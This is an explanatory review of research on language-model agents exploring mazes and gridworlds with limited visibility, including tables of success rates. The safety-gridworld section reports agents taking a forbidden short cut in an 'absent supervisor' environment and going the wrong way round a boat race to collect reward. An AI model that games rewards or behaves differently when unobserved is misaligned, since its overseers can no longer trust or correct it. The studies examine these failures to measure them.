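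Arghal and colleagues also tried to predict the model's moves from its internal activity. Their decoder predicted a move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time using activity from before the model reasoned about it, and 66.5 per cent using activity from afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, activity from before the reasoning gave more accurate predictions. The grid map they recovered from the activity also became less accurate after reasoning, falling from about 75 per cent of cells correct to 60. They suggest that reasoning shifts the emphasis from the wider layout to the next move.

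That would be a disadvantage in a grid the agent has to explore. Their trial with hidden cells, reported in an appendix, is consistent with this but doesn't test the link. In that trial, fog covers each cell until the agent comes within three cells of it with no wall in between. The cell then stays visible for the rest of the run. The prompt also contains the agent's past positions and moves and the full conversation so far.

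GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps for no reason, tried to walk into walls and headed for dead ends it had already uncovered. Neither setting its reasoning effort to high nor putting its earlier reasoning back into the prompt helped. Its reasoning was almost entirely about the next step from the current cell and rarely mentioned past moves. The larger GPT-OSS-120B also rarely mentioned backtracking. Arghal and colleagues found the same mistakes in GPT-5.1-Thinking, which they describe as a frontier model, except that they did not observe it trying to walk into walls.

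Arghal and colleagues give no success rates for these trials, so it is unclear how often the mistakes mattered. Forgetting the layout can't have caused them, because the map still showed everything the agent had uncovered. This map is close to the "perfect memory" view that Tao and colleagues use for comparison in POBAX. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the models had not trained on similar problems and that training on mathematics and code does not carry over to mazes. They leave partial observability to future work.

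### What a failure under fog means

Arghal and colleagues preferred full observability partly because a failure under partial observability may only show that the agent is bad at exploring. Under partial observability, their measures would also be unfair to an agent that explores perfectly. Suppose an agent starts at the junction of two ten-cell corridors, with the goal at the end of one. If it can see everything, it needs ten moves, so the limit is 15. If its view is limited, it has to guess. If it guesses wrong, it walks seven cells before it can see that the end is empty, walks seven back and needs another ten to reach the goal, for a total of 24. The run ends at move 15 and counts as a failure, and seven of the 15 moves count as wrong. A perfect explorer would therefore fail half its runs even though it was pursuing the goal throughout.

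Comparing the agent with the best possible explorer can correct for this, but an agent that still falls short may have misunderstood the map, misjudged its options, or judged them correctly and chosen badly anyway. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these failures. Their agents had 24 steps to reach the goal on a 5×5 grid. At each step, they observed only the four adjacent cells, while cells they had already observed stayed in memory.

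| Model | Reached the goal | Runs with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 58.1% | 41.6% |

Luo and colleagues recovered the partial map from the models' internal activity with very high accuracy. They also trained a linear readout to rank the four possible moves by the remaining distance to the goal, treating unknown cells as free. In 37.5 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's decisions, the readout picked the best move while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in 0.1 per cent.

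If that is right, many failures under limited visibility happen because the model chooses badly despite having the information to choose well. The evidence is not conclusive, since a trained readout can extract information that the model does not use. When Luo and colleagues changed the model's internal activity along the direction the readout had found, its choices changed little and inconsistently. Changes based on how the activity naturally differs between better and worse options had a more reliable effect. Their ranking also rewards short routes through unknown cells and gives no credit for moves that would reveal more of the map.

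Both studies tested GPT-OSS-20B. Nearly all its moves were optimal on the smallest fully visible grids, but it failed nearly half the time on an even smaller grid where it could see only the adjacent cells. The studies also used different layouts, prompts and measures, so the gap can't be attributed to limited visibility alone.

### Finding a way with a partial map

*LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) tested nine models on three layouts of 19×21 cells. Each move reveals the 5×5 cells around the agent, which then stay on the map. The agent always knows its own position and, in the navigation task, the position of the goal. It has 400 steps. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded with no worked examples in the prompt, with the average number of steps in those runs in brackets.

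| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path on the full map | (26) | (25) | (24) |
| GPT-5 | 100% (26) | 100% (48) | 100% (32) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% (29) | 100% (52) | 100% (43) |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% (60) | 0% | 100% (56) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% (60) | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100% (106) | 0% | 0% |
| Random moves | 8% (282) | 3% (316) | 7.8% (283) |

Of the other four models, DeepSeek-R1 reached the goal in 30 per cent of runs on the easy and hard layouts, and the other three never reached it. Adding five worked examples to the prompt shortened GPT-5-mini's route on the easy layout from 60 steps to 28, but Llama's success rate on that layout fell from 100 to 38 per cent.

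GPT-5's perfect success rate does not necessarily conflict with what Arghal and colleagues observed in the slightly newer GPT-5.1-Thinking. In their fog, the agent did not know where the goal was, and they described wasteful moves, not failures. GPT-5 also took nearly twice as many steps as the shortest path required on the medium layout. Sandfuchs and colleagues explain such detours by simple habits, such as setting off straight ahead, but some of the extra steps may have been unavoidable for any agent without the full map. Comparison with a conventional planner that recalculates its route as the map grows would have shown how many, but Sandfuchs and colleagues left such planners out because they were studying models working without tools.

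In a separate exploration task with no goal, the agent had to uncover as much of the map as possible. Random moves uncovered 54, 46 and 36 per cent of the three layouts. Without worked examples, six of the nine models did worse than that on the easy and medium layouts, and five did worse on the hard one. Many kept going up and to the right until they got stuck in a corner, sometimes in loops that lasted more than a hundred steps.

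An agent's ability to reach a known place was poor evidence that it could search. On the hard layout, GPT-OSS-120B always reached a marked goal but uncovered only 59 per cent of the map when told to explore, and 45 per cent when also given worked examples. On the medium layout, GPT-5-mini uncovered 99 per cent of the map in the exploration task but never reached the goal in the navigation task. Limited sight alone is unlikely to explain these results. Sandfuchs and colleagues suggest that what GPT-5-mini learned did not generalise well across layouts.

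The navigation prompt also contained something like a safety rule, telling the agent to step onto a wall "under no circumstances". Most of the open-weight models hit walls anyway, even though any wall next to the agent is inside its 5×5 view. Only GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B came close to never doing so. The models that hit walls broke an explicit rule about cells they could see, so a wider view would not obviously have helped.

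### Maps, transcripts and notes

It is less obvious how to give memory to a language-model agent than to a small network. Sandfuchs and colleagues supplied the current map and the previous one. They had found that longer histories led to loops and distraction, although they report no figures for this. Arghal and colleagues supplied the whole conversation and saw backtracking. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the history supplied, but a short, current map may well serve an agent better than a long record from which it would have to work out the same map.

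Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, tested agents in an empty 5×5 grid and gave them a written log of every move. When the prompt gave the reward's location, four models, each tested with three kinds of prompt, found the reward in 95 to 100 per cent of episodes. When the reward was in a random place that the agents could not see, success fell to between 27 and 86 per cent. The agents often returned to cells they had already visited, despite having the log.

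| Model, reward hidden | Choose an action | Plan, then choose | Plan from the log, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 43% | 49% | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 70% | 84% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 68% | 27% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 68% | 86% | 86% |

Explicitly telling the agent to use its log was never better than only asking it to plan, except with Gemini 1.0, which did best without a plan. The comparison changes little besides what the agent sees, but the visible reward was always in the top-right corner, while the hidden one moved between episodes. The models are also several generations old.

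An agent can also explore before it has a task and write down what it learns. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let models explore three text environments for up to 100 steps without a task: a simulated household, a science laboratory and a crafting game with hidden recipes. The researchers had listed checkpoints for each environment, such as places, objects and the actions they allow, and measured the share that each model discovered. They then gave the model's notes to another agent, always Qwen3-4B, which had to carry out tasks in the same environment.

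| Explorer | Checkpoints discovered | Change in Qwen3-4B's success rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |

The second agent did slightly worse with notes from a poor explorer than with no notes. Reinforcement learning on tasks, the usual way to improve such agents, made them explore less. This resembles the hidden-hazard problem, where an agent that learned while able to see everything would have no reason to look.

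Ye and colleagues then alternated the two kinds of training, rewarding the model for completing tasks in some rounds and for reaching checkpoints in others. Qwen3-4B's average success rate was 77.2 per cent, compared with 73.9 per cent after training on tasks alone, and it rose to 79.5 per cent with a round of exploration beforehand. In failed episodes, agents trained only on tasks repeated actions 63 per cent of the time and never recovered from an error. Agents whose training included exploration repeated actions 25 per cent of the time and recovered from errors 20 per cent of the time.

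These agents used up steps by exploring but faced no other penalty. None of the results include accident counts, and a reward for checkpoints encourages an agent to try everything once. In environments where some actions cause lasting harm, this training could make an agent more dangerous, so a safety test would have to report both coverage and violations.

All these findings depend on which models were available at the time. The newest models in the exploration tests are GPT-5.1-Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, and by May 2026 Li and colleagues were already citing GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples of advanced models. The difference between GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the table suggests that exploration improves a great deal from one model to another. The failures under fog were observed in earlier models, and newer ones may have overcome some of them.

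### Safety rules hidden on a visible grid

Tests that measure safety often hide something other than the state. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on five environments from the AI Safety Gridworlds of Leike and colleagues. The prompt shows the layout and explains how to move and what earns reward, but it omits the performance function and doesn't mention safety or danger.

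After each episode, the agent learns at which steps it did something dangerous, but not what was wrong or how bad it was. This is the one-bit signal in the title. In each of three rounds, the agent completes three episodes, then reviews what happened and rewrites a short list of rules, which is all it keeps for the next round. The table gives Claude's median performance score over three seeds in the last round, alongside scores for two comparison agents.

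| Environment | With danger signals | Rules revised without danger signals | Fixed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 43 | 35 | 38 |
| Off switch | 42 | 38 | 38 |
| Absent supervisor | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Boat race | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Whisky and gold | 44 | 44 | −4 |

In the side-effects environment, the agent has to move a box out of the way without pushing it into a corner, where it would stay for good. Claude inferred from the danger signals alone that approaching the box from the north is dangerous and approaching it from the west is safe. In whisky and gold, the agent can see the whisky, but the prompt calls it an "item" and does not mention its effect on later moves. Both agents that revised their own rules learned to avoid it.

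The absent supervisor environment was harder. Gallego writes that the agent reached the best score of 41 with both models, but the full results give Claude a median of 25. An average of 25 over three episodes is what an agent would get by taking the forbidden short cut twice (17 each) and the long way round once (41). The same agent received no danger signals in that round, which is compatible with its score because the signal occurs only when the performance score is lower than the visible reward. When the supervisor is present, the short cut lowers both by 30 points, so no signal follows. The lack of signals therefore did not mean that the agent had stopped using the short cut.

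The comparison without danger signals also has a flaw. Gallego concludes that revising rules using reward alone makes agents less safe, mainly because of the boat race, where this agent went from the best behaviour to going round the wrong way for points. But after every episode, including the dangerous ones, the agent's prompt contained the statement "No safety warnings" and an instruction to use that information. The agent was therefore misinformed, and one that received no statement about safety might have behaved differently.

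False alarms lowered Claude's score less than one might expect. With a spurious warning on half of the safe steps, the score fell by 15 per cent on average, but by 59 per cent in the absent-supervisor environment. Gallego did not test missed alarms, which correspond to false "safe" readings in the hidden-hazard problem, but expects them to be worse.

Gallego also wrote five text versions with the same kinds of hidden safety problem, set in work such as migrating a database, deploying software and reviewing compliance. When given danger signals, both models had stopped triggering warnings in all five by the third and final round. A text scenario may resemble real work more than a grid does, but its prompt can still contain all the information the agent needs. In a real database migration, the agent would often have to find out first what depends on the database.

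These experiments do not compare full and partial observability. In the gridworlds, the model wrote out the complete sequence of moves before the agent took the first one, so the agent could not react to what it saw on the way. This works when the grid is visible and mostly predictable. If part of the grid were hidden, the agent would have to commit to a route before seeing it, so the method would need a new observation after each step or two. The closest evidence is Gallego's remark that detailed descriptions of how the environment works were essential. With minimal descriptions, the agents could not think of other routes, and the danger signals were useless to them. Gallego gives no figures for this, and the remark concerns knowledge of the rules more than observation of the current state.

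### Household hazards with limited sight

*SAPO*, a 2025 benchmark, combines hidden state with a range of household hazards. A language model plans household tasks step by step, under physical constraints and what is termed strict partial observability. The scoring tracks the environment's state and checks the constraints as the agent acts, so a plausible plan alone isn't enough to pass.

The models performed poorly, and even o4-mini, one of the stronger ones, succeeded in only 28 per cent of cases when the prompt stated the safety constraints. Performance fell sharply when the constraints were implicit and the agent had to infer them from common sense. These models are also from 2025, so the figure may not reflect the current limit.

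The 28 per cent figure reflects several difficulties. An agent may fail because it overlooks a hazard it cannot see, plans something physically impossible or ignores a rule it has read. The summary of results reports no runs on the same tasks with full observability. To isolate the effect of partial observability, researchers would have to give the same model the same tasks with a complete list of the objects in the house and their condition, while keeping the hazards, constraints and scoring unchanged.
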